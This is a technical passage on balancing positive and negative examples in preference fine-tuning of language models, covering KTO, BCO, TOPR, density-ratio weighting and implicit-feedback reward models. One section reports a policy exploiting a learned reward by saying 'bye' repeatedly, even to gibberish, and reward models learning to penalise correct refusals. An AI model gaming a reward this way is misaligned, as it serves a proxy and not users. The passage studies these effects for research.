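With p at 0.5 and c at 0.8, each positive has a weight of 0.2 and each negative 1.8, so the effective proportion of positives is 10%, the same as in a dataset with 10% positives and no baseline. Setting the formula equal to 50% gives c = 2p − 1, which is the average reward. Subtracting the average reward therefore gives the two classes equal total weight, however rare one of them is.

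The table applies the formula to a dataset with one positive for every ten negatives. The middle column is the class weight λ_D when λ_U is 1. It is also how many times as often a developer would have to draw each positive as each negative.

| Effective proportion of positives | Class weight or sampling rate | Baseline c |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 1 | 0 |
| 20% | 2.5 | −0.43 |
| 50% | 10 | −0.82 |
| 57% | 13.3 | −0.86 |
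| 60% | 15 | −0.88 |

In REINFORCE, all three methods give the same expected update, up to an overall factor. KTO's reference point is inside the sigmoid, so the formula does not apply to it. The reference point shifts the balance between positive and negative examples by changing which examples saturate the sigmoid.

### KTO's rule

Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the class weights so that

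1 ≤ λ_D n_D / (λ_U n_U) ≤ 3/2

where n_D and n_U are the numbers of positive and negative examples. Hugging Face gives a narrower range, from 1 to 4/3. With one positive for every ten negatives and λ_U at 1, the KTO paper's range puts λ_D between 10 and 15, and Hugging Face's puts it between 10 and 13.3.

The rule also suggests that the λ_U of 1.58 reported for KTO in the BCO experiments was a misprint for λ_D, because equal total weights on that dataset require a λ_D of 1.59.

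Ethayarajh and colleagues found the range by experiment. A ratio of 4:3 worked best on data sampled from three sets of human preferences, whichever class was in the minority, while 1:1 worked best on UltraFeedback. They suggest that positives deserve slightly more weight because most benchmarks reward good answers more than they punish bad ones. For tasks such as preventing toxic output, they think giving negatives more weight may work better.

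### Dropping 90% of the positives

To test KTO on imbalanced data, Ethayarajh and colleagues randomly discarded positive examples before training Llama-7B. Discarding 90% of them left one positive for every ten negatives, and most negatives no longer had a preferred response to the same prompt. They weighted each positive by λ_D = 13.33 and each negative by λ_U = 1, so the total weights on positives and negatives were in a 4:3 ratio. The model still outperformed one trained with DPO on the full data, with GPT-4 as the judge.

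This shows that KTO can work with few positives, but not how much the weighting helped, because the paper gives no score for the same data with λ_D = 1. KTO also already significantly outperformed DPO on the full data with Llama-7B when neither followed supervised fine-tuning, so it could lose some quality with fewer positives and still outperform DPO.

A large class weight makes updates noisier. An effective batch of 32, the size used in these experiments, would contain 2.9 positives on average. With λ_D at 13.33, positives get 30% of the total weight in a batch that contains one of them, and 71% in a batch that contains five. If individual gradients are equally noisy, their weighted average is about as noisy as an unweighted average over eight examples.

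Drawing positives more often would keep the batches closer to the target, but each positive would appear about 13 times as often as each negative. Repeating an example also differs from weighting it heavily in a single step, because KTO recalculates the gradient each time the example appears, so later updates are smaller if the policy has already learned it.

### What the class weights did on UltraFeedback

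In the KTO paper, Ethayarajh and colleagues also varied λ_D with balanced data. They trained Zephyr-β-SFT on UltraFeedback with λ_U fixed at 1. The first row gives the model's scores before this training.

| λ_D | Nominal proportion of positives | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 57.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 | 46.3 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 57.4 | 47.0 | 32.2 | 30.5 |
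| 0.75 | 43% | 58.3 | 52.0 | 30.3 | 50.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 58.6 | 53.5 | 30.9 | 52.6 |
| 1.33 | 57% | 58.5 | 52.0 | 32.8 | 45.4 |
| 2 | 67% | 58.1 | 43.0 | 32.1 | 45.3 |

On BBH, halving λ_D cut the score from 52.6 to 30.5, well below the model's starting score. BBH counts only exact matches, so some of the drop could come from answers in the wrong format. GSM8K scores also peaked at equal weights, while MMLU and HumanEval scores changed little.

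These results support equal weights for this dataset, but not the whole recommended range. Setting λ_D to 1.33, which is within the range, lowered the BBH score by 7.2 points, while setting it to 0.75, which is outside the range, lowered it by only 2.0. The paper reports no repeated runs, so small differences are weak evidence.

KTO resembles supervised fine-tuning when it is trained only on positive examples. In a separate test of this setup, KTO averaged 31.1 across six benchmarks with β at 0.1 and 29.6 with β at 0.01, while supervised fine-tuning averaged 29.7.

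Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, tested unequal numbers of positive and negative examples on LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a language model that writes by gradually filling in masked text. They removed some examples from one class at a time and adjusted the class weights so that both classes had equal total weight. Removing positive examples reduced the win rate much more than removing negative ones, which they interpret as the method benefiting more from positive examples.

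Another possible explanation is their baseline, the plain average of the log-ratios in the batch, which shifts toward the larger class, as Ma and colleagues warned. If positives have log-ratios of 20 nats and negatives −20, with β at 0.1 and ten negatives for each positive, the baseline is −16.4. Positives then get only 9% of the weight, even with λ_D at 10 to offset the imbalance. If negatives were the rare class and were upweighted tenfold instead, positives would get 91%. The two classes may therefore have had unequal influence on training even though their nominal weights were equal.

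### Accuracy that peaks at 10 to 20% positives

Le Roux and colleagues tested the balance between positive and negative examples directly. They had Llama 3 8B write 16 solutions to each GSM8K training problem and 32 to each problem in MATH, a harder set from high school competitions. They labeled each solution by its final answer, then trained the model for one pass with their tapered method, TOPR. For GSM8K, they built two datasets of 50,000 solutions, one with 10% correct and one with 50% correct, and used the baseline to vary the effective proportion of correct solutions from about 1% to 100%.

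Accuracy on both datasets was highest at an effective proportion of 10 to 20% and fell markedly above 50%. This best range corresponded to very different baselines on the two datasets. The best proportion on MATH was also 10 to 20%.

Sampling worked slightly but consistently better than using a baseline at the same effective proportion of correct solutions. At 10%, the sampled dataset has 5,000 correct and 45,000 incorrect solutions, all with a weight of 1. The balanced dataset has 25,000 of each, with a weight of 0.2 on correct solutions and 1.8 on incorrect ones. The total weight on each class is identical, but the sampled dataset contains 20,000 more incorrect solutions. Its equal weights also make the average gradient less noisy.

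The same paper has a sampling scheme for models that already solve most problems. It generates 64 solutions to each problem, keeps only the first correct one, and fills the rest of the dataset with randomly chosen wrong ones. Le Roux and colleagues call it Anna Karenina sampling, after Tolstoy's line about happy and unhappy families. Over repeated rounds of training on GSM8K, accuracy reached 79.6% with this scheme, compared with 75.4% with uniform sampling. The scheme helped less in early rounds on MATH, where the model had few correct solutions to discard.

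This gain may come partly from a shift toward harder problems. If the model solves a problem 58 times out of 64, uniform sampling draws almost ten correct solutions for each wrong one. The new scheme keeps one correct solution and at most six wrong ones, so the problem has much less influence.

A baseline c also changes the weight of each problem. If the model solves a problem with probability s, the average weight of its solutions is 1 + (1 − 2s)c. When c is 0.8, the weight is 1.64 for a problem that the model solves 10% of the time and 0.36 for one it solves 90% of the time. When c is −0.8, these weights are reversed. Le Roux and colleagues suggest that the extra weight on hard problems may help the model generalize, but they did not vary difficulty and the balance of labels separately.

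### Nominal weights and the actual share of the gradient

The proportions so far are nominal because they multiply the number of examples in each class by a fixed weight. The model learns from gradients, which sum to g₊ over the positive examples and g₋ over the negative ones. In KTO, each class's actual share also depends on saturation and on the size and direction of ∇log π_θ.

Saturation alone can reverse the balance. In the dataset with ten negatives per positive, setting λ_D to 13.33 gives the positives a nominal 57% of the weight. This large λ_D might raise the positives' log-ratios to 40 nats while the negatives' fall only to −10. With z0 at 0 and β at 0.1, the positives would then have 11% of the weight.

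An example's effect on the policy also depends on the size of its gradient. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* that the gradient of log π with respect to a chosen token's own logit is 1 minus the token's probability. A token with a probability of 0.82 gives 0.18, and one with a probability of 0.45 gives 0.55. If the policy already gives correct answers high probability, they change it less than wrong answers do at the same weight. *ASymPO* checks for this kind of imbalance by multiplying each response's weight by its average negative log-probability per token and comparing the totals for the two classes. This takes little compute, but it measures the size of the loss instead of the gradient.

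Response length also affects the weight each example gets. KTO sums log-probabilities over tokens, so a response ten times as long has a gradient about three to ten times as large, depending on how well the token gradients align. Le Roux and colleagues divided the loss by length, which removes most of this effect. Decugis and colleagues point out that failed attempts at reasoning problems are often longer than successful ones, which would give negatives a larger share of the gradient in KTO.

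Gradients that point in similar directions also have a larger sum. For example, if the average cosine similarity between two gradients is 0.25 among positives and 0.04 among negatives, the average of many unit-length gradients has a length of 0.5 for positives and 0.2 for negatives. Decugis and colleagues found in a 7-billion-parameter model that the internal representations of correct attempts were much more alike than those of failures, so the gradients of correct attempts may be more alike too.

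A developer can measure the actual share by computing g₊ and g₋ in separate backward passes. In a coupled loss, both passes must use the baseline from the whole batch. Comparing the lengths of the two gradients gives a rough answer, but it ignores how much they cancel. Projecting each onto their sum g gives shares that add up to 1:

share of positives = (g₊ · g) / ‖g‖²

For example, if g₊ is (4, 2) and g₋ is (−3, 2), their lengths are 4.5 and 3.6, which would give positives a 55% share. Projecting each vector onto their sum, (1, 4), gives positives 71%. With projection, a share can also be negative or above 100% if one of the vectors points against the sum.

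A gradient averaged over three positives is noisier than one averaged over 29 negatives, and noise makes a gradient look longer. Averaging each class's gradients over many batches at a fixed checkpoint reduces this error. The optimizer also rescales each parameter's gradient, so raw gradients don't show how much each class contributes to the step. With Adam, a developer can measure those contributions by keeping a separate running average of gradients for each class and dividing both by the same scaling term. The two results add up to the actual step, apart from weight decay.

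Hugging Face's KTO trainer logs only one gradient norm for both classes, but it also logs the average reward of each class (β times the log-ratio), which allows a rough check on saturation. If the average reward is 3 for positives and −1 for negatives, and the logged KL is 0, σ′ is about 0.045 for positives and 0.197 for negatives. With equal numbers and class weights, positives then have about 19% of the total weight, before accounting for differences in gradient size.

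### Why the best proportions differ

The KTO and TOPR experiments differ in almost every respect. AsymRE is a closer comparison for TOPR, because Arnal and colleagues also trained Llama on its own solutions to mathematics problems. In their experiments, positives needed more than half the weight for training to remain stable. The Llama runs collapsed when the baseline was the average reward, which gives positives an effective proportion of 50%. Training was stable with an offset of −0.1, which raises that proportion to 55% for a problem that the model solves half the time.

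The clearest difference between the two methods is that AsymRE keeps the weight on a wrong answer fixed, while TOPR reduces it as the policy becomes less likely to write that answer. Suppose positives have a nominal proportion of 10%, so they start with 10% of the weight. Once the policy is a tenth as likely to write the wrong answers, TOPR has reduced their total weight from 0.9 to 0.09, and positives have 53% of the weight. The actual proportion of positives in TOPR could therefore end up close to the one KTO recommends.

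Huo and colleagues give a theoretical reason why this matters, based on the ratio of total negative weight to total positive weight. If the ratio is below 1, training on fixed data can settle at a stable point beyond the positive examples, on the side away from the negatives. At a ratio of 1, the policy generally drifts without end, and above 1 it has no stable point. If positive examples effectively make up 10 to 20% of the total weight, the ratio is between 4 and 9, which would be unstable without tapering.

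For example, a policy might draw a number from a normal distribution with a fixed spread. If the positive examples average 1 and the negatives average −1, the policy's mean settles at 1 with no negative weight, at 3 with a ratio of 0.5, and at 19 with a ratio of 0.9. Huo and colleagues prove that for such policies, shrinking the weight of negatives toward zero as they become unlikely restores the pull toward the positives at any finite ratio. A strong enough penalty for leaving the reference model also restores stability. Their simulation placed the best action beyond the positives, so some push away from the negatives was bound to help. Moderate negative weight raised the reward above what positives alone achieved, but more negative weight made training collapse.

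Tests of tapering have covered stability but not the best proportion of positive to negative examples. Le Roux and colleagues trained on data with about 33% wrong answers. Plain REINFORCE improved at first, then collapsed into mostly unusable output, while TOPR kept improving. The overall majority of correct answers did not prevent this collapse, perhaps because wrong answers still outnumbered correct ones on hard problems. With 60% wrong answers and almost no gradient clipping, TOPR still improved the model, while ordinary importance weights, which have no upper limit, raised the share of bad answers from 12% to 31%. But both methods reduce the weight of unlikely wrong answers. A fair test of tapering as the explanation would repeat the sweep of effective proportions with fixed weights on the negatives.

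The source of the data may also matter. A model's own wrong answers show mistakes it is likely to make, while another model's wrong answers may contain mistakes it would never make. Cao and colleagues similarly argue that failures from a different policy are not particularly worth learning from. Le Roux and colleagues tested only solutions that the model had written at the start of each round, whereas UltraFeedback contains responses from many models. But Arnal and colleagues also used the model's own solutions, so the source of the data cannot by itself explain why TOPR worked best with so few positives.

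Negatives from other sources may also help. Huo and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A program unrelated to the model supplied both correct and incorrect answers. The chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts was 14.0% with positives only, 14.2% with reduced weight on all negatives, and 15.7% with reduced weight on only the unlikely negatives. These are the best results from two-seed tuning runs, so the differences are tentative. No study appears to vary the effective proportion on the same prompts with answers from different models.

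Decugis and colleagues varied the balance in on-policy training, where every answer is recent and written by the model. They divided the weight on failures by a constant δ, so the effective proportion of positives is δ/(1 + δ). They used a δ of 0.3 or 0.5 (23% or 33% positives) in their 7-billion-parameter runs and 0.8 (44%) in their 32-billion-parameter run. These values lie between the two recommendations. The model's choices became less varied with more weight on successes and more varied with more weight on failures. Decugis and colleagues advise starting with equal weights and favoring failures only if variety collapses. They also suggest that small models need more weight on failures because their correct answers rely on a few fragile patterns.

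Saturation could explain part of the disagreement or widen it. If KTO's z0 is well above zero, positives with a nominal share of 50% can contribute 80% or more of the gradient. If z0 is near zero and the positives have saturated first, they can contribute less than 20%. Neither paper reports the gradient of each class, so the actual shares in the two sets of experiments are unknown.

The measure of success cannot fully explain why the papers differ, because both report accuracy on GSM8K. KTO scored 53.5 on it with equal class weights and 47.0 with 33% of the weight on positives. But KTO was trained on general conversations, in which a rejected response may still be good, while TOPR was trained on mathematics problems with checkable answers. One of TOPR's clearest effects was to reduce the number of solutions that never stated a final answer in the required format. Negatives may deserve more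 weight when they are clearly wrong, but neither paper tested this separately.

The best proportion may also change during training. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) splits DPO's update into its positive and negative parts and measures whether each moves the model toward chosen target outputs. In one pattern, the positive part moved the model toward the targets early in training while the negative part moved it away, and later the roles reversed. For data unlike the training set, the negative part helped only later in training. A fixed class weight cannot adjust to such changes. Decugis and colleagues' method, FADE, adjusts the balance during training and outperformed the best fixed settings on a programming benchmark, but it also changes which problems get the most weight.

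## When positive and negative examples come from different prompts

Class weights set the total influence of positive and negative examples, but they don't change which prompts those examples come from. In a log of thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the two classes can come from very different prompts. Hugging Face's *BCO Trainer* describes a deployed model that is good at writing but bad at coding, so most of its thumbs-up go to writing answers and most of its thumbs-down go to code. The label then reflects topic as well as quality, and a policy can fit the labels by making code less likely in general.

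Jung and colleagues found a similar pattern in UltraFeedback. They used answers from one model, GPT-3.5-turbo, and counted only the top helpfulness score as a thumbs-up. Labels were balanced for prompts from three chat and instruction datasets, but question-answering prompts and those from FLAN, a collection of language tasks, had far fewer positives.

### A batch of four

Suppose a batch holds two good writing answers and two bad coding answers, all with log-ratios of 0, and β is 0.1. The policy then shifts so that the log-probability of typical answers to writing prompts rises by 10 nats and that of code falls by 10, whether the answers are good or bad. On coding prompts, the lost probability goes to other kinds of response, such as prose or refusals.

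The table shows the average loss for this batch and for a second batch, which has a good and a bad answer to each of two prompts, one about writing and one about coding.

| Batch | Loss | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good writing, bad code | BCO | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Good and bad answers to both prompts | BCO | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Good and bad answers to both prompts | DPO | 0.69 | 0.69 |

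In the first batch, the blunt change lowers the loss, although the policy is no better at telling good answers from bad ones. BCO's baseline would cancel a change that moved all four log-ratios equally, but here the positives rise by as much as the negatives fall, so it stays at 0. With z0 at 0, KTO's loss would also fall, from 0.50 to 0.27.

In the second batch, the bad writing answer becomes more likely along with the good one, and the good code becomes less likely along with the bad code. BCO penalizes the bad writing answer's increase and the good code's decrease. DPO subtracts one answer's change from the other's within each pair, so the changes cancel and the shift does not reduce the DPO loss.

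### Weighting the negatives by a density ratio

The first version of the BCO paper, from 2024, contains a correction for this problem. BCO's loss is an upper bound on the DPO loss only if its positive and negative terms average over the same prompts. Write p⁺(x) for the distribution of prompts with positive responses and p⁻(x) for that of prompts with negative ones. If ℓ⁻(x) is the average loss on negative responses to prompt x, then

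E_{x∼p⁺}[ℓ⁻(x)] = Σ_x p⁻(x) · [p⁺(x)/p⁻(x)] · ℓ⁻(x) = E_{x∼p⁻}[w(x) ℓ⁻(x)]

where w(x) = p⁺(x)/p⁻(x). Multiplying the loss of each negative example by this density ratio makes the negatives count as if their prompts came from the same distribution as the positives' prompts.

Nobody can compute either density directly, but Bayes' rule turns their ratio into a classification problem:

w(x) = [P(good|x) / P(bad|x)] · [P(bad) / P(good)]

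Jung and colleagues estimate P(good|x) from the prompt alone. A frozen model with 137 million parameters embeds each prompt, and logistic regression predicts the probability that the prompt came from the positive set rather than the negative set. If that probability is 0.8, a negative response to the prompt gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. If it is 0.2, the weight is 0.25.

These weights leave out the second factor in the formula, which is 1 only if the two classes are equally common, as Jung and colleagues assume. With one positive for every ten negatives, a classifier trained on all the data might give a prompt a 0.2 probability of being from the positive set. The correct weight would then be (0.2 / 0.8) × 10 = 2.5. Training the classifier on equal numbers of prompts from each set avoids the problem.

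Suppose 80% of the positives answer writing prompts and 20% answer coding prompts, and the negatives have the opposite mix. Weighting the negatives by 4 on writing and 0.25 on coding gives writing 80% of their total weight, matching its share of the positives. With the baseline at 0, the blunt change lowers the unweighted loss from 0.69 to 0.51 but raises the weighted loss to 0.81, the same as in the batch with both labels for each prompt.

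The weights depend on the dataset, not the batch, so they add no new coupling between examples. However, they add noise, and in this example an average over 1,000 weighted negatives is about as noisy as an average over 310 equally weighted ones.

The method also assumes that the embedding captures whatever makes the two sets of prompts differ. If thumbs-down ratings come mainly from hard coding questions and the embedding encodes only that a question is about code, difficulty is still confounded with quality.

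Another drawback is that the correction moves the comparison to prompts the model already handles well. Coding failures, which the model most needs to learn from, get a quarter of their original weight. Jung and colleagues also tried the reverse, weighting the positives by p⁻(x)/p⁺(x) so that the rare good coding answers count more. This version beat every other method on one dataset but did worse than unweighted BCO on another.

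### When the two sets of prompts hardly overlap

If 99% of positives concern writing and 99% of negatives concern coding, a negative about writing gets a weight of 99 and one about coding gets 0.01. Nearly all the negative signal then comes from 1% of the negatives, so 1,000 negatives are only about as informative as 10. If the two sets of prompts do not overlap, every negative has a weight of zero, and the loss only makes positive responses more likely. No other weighting would fix this, because the data contain no positive and negative responses to the same kind of prompt.

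Hugging Face's implementation, an optional part of an experimental trainer, limits the weights to between 0.5 and 10 by default. This controls the noise but brings back part of the confound. In the 99% example, writing would have 17% of the negatives' total weight instead of 99%. Even with the moderate mismatch in the 80% example, the lower limit raises the weight of each coding negative from 0.25 to 0.5, which leaves writing with 67% of the total instead of 80%.

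### Tests of the weighting

Jung and colleagues varied the share of UltraFeedback prompts that had both a positive and a negative response. At a share of 0.25, KTO and BCO without the weighting both fell below the starting model on FLAN prompts, which served mostly as negatives. BCO with the weighting stayed above the starting model throughout. This result is expected from the confound, because a model that learns to avoid a whole kind of answer gets worse at the corresponding task.

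The results on ShareGPT, a set of prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT, fit less well. The weighting helped most there when many prompts had both labels, even though the two sets of prompts are more alike in that case and there should have been less to correct.

In a second set of experiments, each dataset contained one model's answers, labeled based on their helpfulness scores. The weighting improved BCO for both base models on all three datasets. Jung and colleagues also tested the weighting separately from the reward shift, BCO's midpoint baseline, on the small language model StableLM-2-1.6B. The table gives win rates against GPT-3.5-turbo.

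| Loss | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Binary cross-entropy | 12.18% |
| With reward shift | 13.75% |
| With density-ratio weighting | 14.84% |
| With both | 16.16% |

The shift alone adds 1.6 points, the weighting alone adds 2.7, and the two together add 4.0. The combined gain is close to the sum of the separate gains, which suggests that the two changes correct different problems. However, Jung and colleagues do not consider either separate gain significant.

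The version of the paper published in 2025 leaves out the weighting and these experiments. Its HelpSteer2 results provide little evidence about the confound. Each prompt in that dataset had two responses with different scores, and only the top score counted as positive, so every positive had a negative for the same prompt. Since 38.65% of the responses were positive, about 77% of prompts had one positive and one negative response.

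### Feedback from separate conversations

Losing the pairs also hurts training, even when the topics match. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* with reward models, which score responses and can guide a policy's training. They randomly discarded one response from each pair in the helpfulness part of Anthropic's preference data, so that every remaining label came from a separate conversation. A reward model trained on these labels with binary cross-entropy was 3% less accurate at picking the better of two responses to the same prompt than one trained on the full pairs. The gap shrank as the number of samples grew and was marginal above 100,000.

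Random deletion leaves good and bad responses with the same mix of prompts, so topic does not confound this test. It shows that unpaired labels can work well in the best case, at least for reward models.

Han and colleagues' main project at Meta used real reactions, which were far from that case. Users of the company's chatbot gave a heart emoji to about 0.1% of messages. The hearts clustered in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and often came at the end of a conversation. A reward model trained to predict them reached an AUROC of 0.85, meaning it scored a message with a heart above one without a heart 85% of the time.

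Topic alone can produce part of such a score. If 60% of messages with hearts and 20% of the others came from emotional conversations, a model that recognized only those conversations would reach 0.70. A stronger check was to score ten versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts. Their average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in how often users gave hearts. Because the prompts were fixed, the differences in score must have come from the responses.

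The reward model had mainly learned tone, and it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. It had also learned to predict hearts for farewells, since messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to receive one. In the policy trained most strongly on this reward, the share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the policy sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to users who had typed gibberish. Training had made farewells more likely in general, not just when a user was leaving.

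In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) labeled responses using people's follow-up messages instead of emojis. In 10,000 exchanges from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, 82% of follow-up messages expressed no clear judgment, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. After further filtering and a search for implicit approval, they had 186,000 labeled responses and trained reward models on them without pairs. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model resists superficial features such as length, their 8-billion-parameter model scored 69.7%, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight conventional reward models. On RewardBench, another test, their model scored 86.0% and the best conventional model scored 95.1%.

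People often complain when a chatbot correctly refuses a harmful request, so these refusals can be mislabeled as bad responses. Peng and colleagues corrected 572 such labels, about 0.3% of the data. Without the correction, their 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on prompts that call for a refusal fell from 90.4% to 28.5%, while its accuracy on harmless prompts that call for an answer rose from 72.0% to 97.0%. The model had evidently learned to score refusals low whatever the request. Han and colleagues saw a milder form of this bias, but filtering their data with a simple safety classifier barely reduced it.

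### When the chance of a reaction depends on the prompt

Logs of clicks and copies add another difficulty, because users often like a response without reacting to it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* that users copy good answers to factual questions but rarely copy casual conversation, even when they like it. Suppose users are satisfied with 70% of responses of both kinds, and copy half of the satisfying factual answers but only 5% of the satisfying conversational ones. The copy rates are then 35% and 3.5%. If a developer treats every uncopied response as negative, factual answers will appear to satisfy users ten times as often as conversational ones.

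Their method, ImplicitRM, trains one estimator for the probability that the user likes a response, q, and another for the probability that the user would react to a response they liked, t. The probability that the user liked an uncopied response is then

q(1 − t) / (1 − qt)

This is 0.54 for the factual answers and 0.69 for the conversational ones. A missing copy lowers the estimate considerably for a factual answer but hardly at all for a conversational one.

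On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, ImplicitRM explained 79% of the variance in the true labels, compared with 65% for ImplicitRM with t frozen and 55% for a model that treated uncopied responses as negative. But Wang and colleagues simulated the reactions and made the chance of a reaction depend on whether the response was good, not on the type of prompt, so the experiment does not test the case that motivates the method. Only the product qt can be estimated from the logs. A copy rate of 35% could mean that users like 70% of responses and copy half of those, or that they like half and copy 70% of those. The proof that the method is unbiased assumes that the estimated probabilities are correct.

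C-BPO's correction for traits shared between writers addresses a related problem. Ma and colleagues estimate the overlap as a fraction α and replace the average negative loss on other people's texts, L_others, with

max(0, L_others − αL_own) / (1 − α)

where L_own is the loss the person's own texts would have if they were negatives. If α is 0.2, L_others is 0.9 and L_own is 1.5, the corrected loss is 0.75. A single α for all prompts assumes that the overlap is the same everywhere, whereas ImplicitRM lets its probabilities vary from response to response.

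A few pairs can help label a larger unpaired dataset. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) uses them to find the score that best separates preferred from rejected responses, then labels unpaired responses as good or bad by whether they score above or below it. Using 1% of UltraFeedback's pairs plus unpaired data, the method consistently outperformed strong baselines that used 10% of the pairs.

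The single threshold could still confound quality with topic. The score is proportional to the policy's average log-probability per token, which may differ between topics for reasons unrelated to quality. If code averaged −0.5 nats per token and stories averaged −2, a threshold equivalent to −1.2 would label most code good and most stories bad. A separate threshold for each topic would avoid this but would require pairs for each topic.

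## What models learn when negative examples dominate

A negative example shows the policy what to avoid but, unlike a positive example, not what to write instead. This matters little when positives have most of the weight in the loss, because the probability removed from the negatives shifts to the positives. When negatives dominate, training can lower the probability of every recorded response, including the good ones, and move the policy toward text that nobody has judged.

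### Why pushing down is harder to control

For a positive example, ordinary fine-tuning minimizes −log π_θ(y|x), which reaches its lowest value of zero when the policy always gives that response. Reversing the sign for a negative example gives log π_θ(y|x), which has no lower bound. Each tenfold cut in the probability lowers the loss by about 2.3, whether the cut is from 10% to 1% or from one in a billion to one in ten billion.

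The gradient on a negative example grows as the response becomes less likely. If each response has its own logit, a step with learning rate η moves the example's logit by η(1 − π), up for a positive and down for a negative, where π is the model's probability for that response. The step shrinks to zero as a positive's probability approaches 1, but grows toward its maximum, η, as a negative's probability approaches 0.

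The step on a negative example also raises the logit of every other response j by ηπ_j, so the most likely of these gains the most. The table shows one step with η = 1 when the negative example is an unlikely response and when it is the most likely one.

| Response | Before | After pushing D down | After pushing A down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80.3% | 59.5% |
| B | 20% | 13.9% | 28.0% |
| C | 9% | 5.6% | 11.3% |
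| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

D started with only 1% of the probability, but pushing it down gives A another ten percentage points, most of them from B and C. C loses more than a third of its probability, even if it is a good answer. Pushing A down doesn't cause this problem, because all the other responses gain probability. Negatives that the policy would rarely write are therefore more dangerous than likely ones.

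*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and attributes to it both the falling probabilities of preferred and rejected responses during DPO and the tendency of some models to start repeating phrases. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) analyzes the effect in a simplified classifier and finds that updates that push probability down make errors grow fastest where the loss curves most sharply. On a quadratic loss with a curvature of 2 and a learning rate of 0.1, an ordinary step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 0.8. A reversed step multiplies it by 1.2, so after 20 reversed steps the distance is 38 times as large. With a curvature of 0.2, it is only 1.5 times as large after the same number of steps.

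### The collapse of plain REINFORCE

Le Roux and colleagues used GSM8K to show how an unbounded negative term affects a real model. They gave correct answers a reward of 1 and wrong answers a reward of −1, with no baseline or KL penalty. They counted a solution as invalid if it lacked the phrase "The answer is", which the examples in the prompt used.

The plain REINFORCE run described earlier collapsed, and most of its outputs were invalid by the end. PPO, a reinforcement learning method that ignores examples whose probability has changed by more than a set ratio, soon stopped improving because most examples had passed that limit. DPO did better but stayed well below TOPR, the tapered method, which was the only one of the four to reduce invalid outputs significantly.

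TOPR differs from plain REINFORCE only in the weight it gives to negative examples, so this comparison shows that this weight caused the collapse. It does not show why the lost probability went to invalid text. A plausible reason is that the data penalized wrong solutions that ended in the right format but did not penalize rambling without an answer.

The linear version of KTO that Ethayarajh and colleagues tested is a second case, because it gives every example a constant weight, as in REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and −1. Its BBH score collapsed, but its GSM8K score rose from 39.0 before training to 42.0, and its MMLU score hardly changed. An unbounded loss can therefore severely damage a model without lowering its scores on some benchmarks. Broken formatting may also be the cause here.

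In Le Roux and colleagues' tests, discarding the negatives and training only on correct solutions prevented the collapse but led to substantially lower accuracy than TOPR. The negatives helped most on problems that the model had rarely or never solved. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* similarly suggests that the negative part of DPO's update may help it generalize better than supervised fine-tuning.

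### How TOPR bounds the negative term

TOPR weights each negative example by its importance ratio ρ = π_θ(y|x)/μ(y|x), capped at 1. Up to a constant factor, a negative example with ρ below 1 adds ρ to the loss under TOPR and 1 + log ρ under plain REINFORCE.

| Ratio ρ | REINFORCE loss | TOPR loss | REINFORCE weight | TOPR weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | −1.3 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
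| 0.001 | −5.9 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 |
| One in a billion | −19.7 | almost 0 | 1 | almost 0 |

TOPR's loss for a negative example cannot fall below zero, so making a wrong answer even less likely soon barely lowers the loss. Le Roux and colleagues prove that this bound requires the example's weight to be able to reach zero. With a minimum weight of 0.01, each further nat of decrease in the answer's log-probability would still lower the loss by 0.01, without limit.

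TOPR keeps the weight of positives at 1, which matters when they are scarce. Le Roux and colleagues found that training on few positives tends to lower the probability of most of the dataset, including correct solutions. They compared TOPR with truncated importance sampling, which applies the capped ratio to both positives and negatives. If a correct solution becomes a hundredth as likely as it was, truncated importance sampling gives it a weight of 0.01, while TOPR still gives it a weight of 1. With few positives, TOPR recovered and truncated importance sampling did not, although truncated importance sampling reached a slightly higher peak accuracy.

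Ordinary importance weights, which have no cap, matched TOPR's accuracy in the standard setup, but the average gradient norm grew during training. In the harsher test mentioned earlier, which used 60% negatives and also raised the limit on the gradient norm from 1 to 100, the model trained with uncapped weights ended with 31% bad outputs, compared with 12% for the base model.

Very large weights are the more likely cause of this failure. The unbounded loss cannot explain it, because uncapped ratios also shrink toward zero for unlikely negatives. If training makes each token of a 200-token solution 2% more likely, the solution's ratio rises to 52. In a batch of eight where the other seven examples have a weight of 1, it would have 88% of the total weight. Since training raises the probability of correct solutions, many of the largest weights may fall on positives. The test changed both the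 label mix and the clipping limit, so it does not show how much each contributed.

On-policy training gradually reduces the influence of negative examples without special weights, because the policy rarely samples a response it has learned to avoid. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, treat this as a limitation, because even very rare failures matter when a model answers billions of queries. They trained DistilGPT2, a small language model, to complete "This man is a" with two inoffensive tokens. Standard methods quickly made offensive completions less likely, but then made little further progress.

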